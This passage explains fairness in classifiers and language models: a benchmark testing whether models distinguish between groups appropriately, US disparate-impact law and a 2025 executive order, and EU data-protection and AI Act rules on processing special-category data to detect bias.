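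By all the criteria so far, a difference between groups is at least suspicious. Wang, Phan and colleagues, in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), argue that this suspicion is often a mistake for language models. The same problem arose when toxicity filters had to handle "white power" and "black power". Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of questions, about 16,000 in all, to test whether models distinguish between groups when, and only when, they should. Models that did well on existing fairness tests did not necessarily do well on these questions, and some methods of reducing bias made models do worse on them.

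It helps to separate questions of fact, such as whether a law applies differently to two groups, from questions of value, such as whether it should. For a classifier, whether sex changes the risk of a disease is a question of fact. Whether an employer may use sex to correct for past discrimination is a question of value, and test data can't resolve it.

### US and EU law

Title VII prohibits both disparate treatment and disparate impact. An employer whose screening tool rejects far more members of one group must show that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business. Claims under the US Constitution are harder to win with statistics. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), as Anthis and Veitch note, the Supreme Court held that a racial disparity in death sentences was not enough to prove a violation without evidence that race had played a part in the decision.

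Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. It doesn't repeal the statute, which only Congress can do, and applicants can still bring their own lawsuits, as in the class action over Workday's screening tools. Employers will probably now worry more about using race or sex to correct a tool than about leaving its results unequal, because federal agencies are less likely to pursue unequal results, while such a correction can still be challenged as disparate treatment.

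European law leaves more room to correct indirect discrimination, according to Lohaus and colleagues, but data protection law makes the necessary data harder to collect. Organisations may normally process data on racial or ethnic origin only on narrow grounds, because it belongs to the "special categories" of personal data. Sex is not a special category, so a European developer can test for sex bias much more easily than for racial bias.

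Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, a class that includes hiring tools. They may process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The exception does not permit them to decide cases by race. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it beyond high-risk systems, so developers of other classifiers should check the current consolidated text before relying on the exception.
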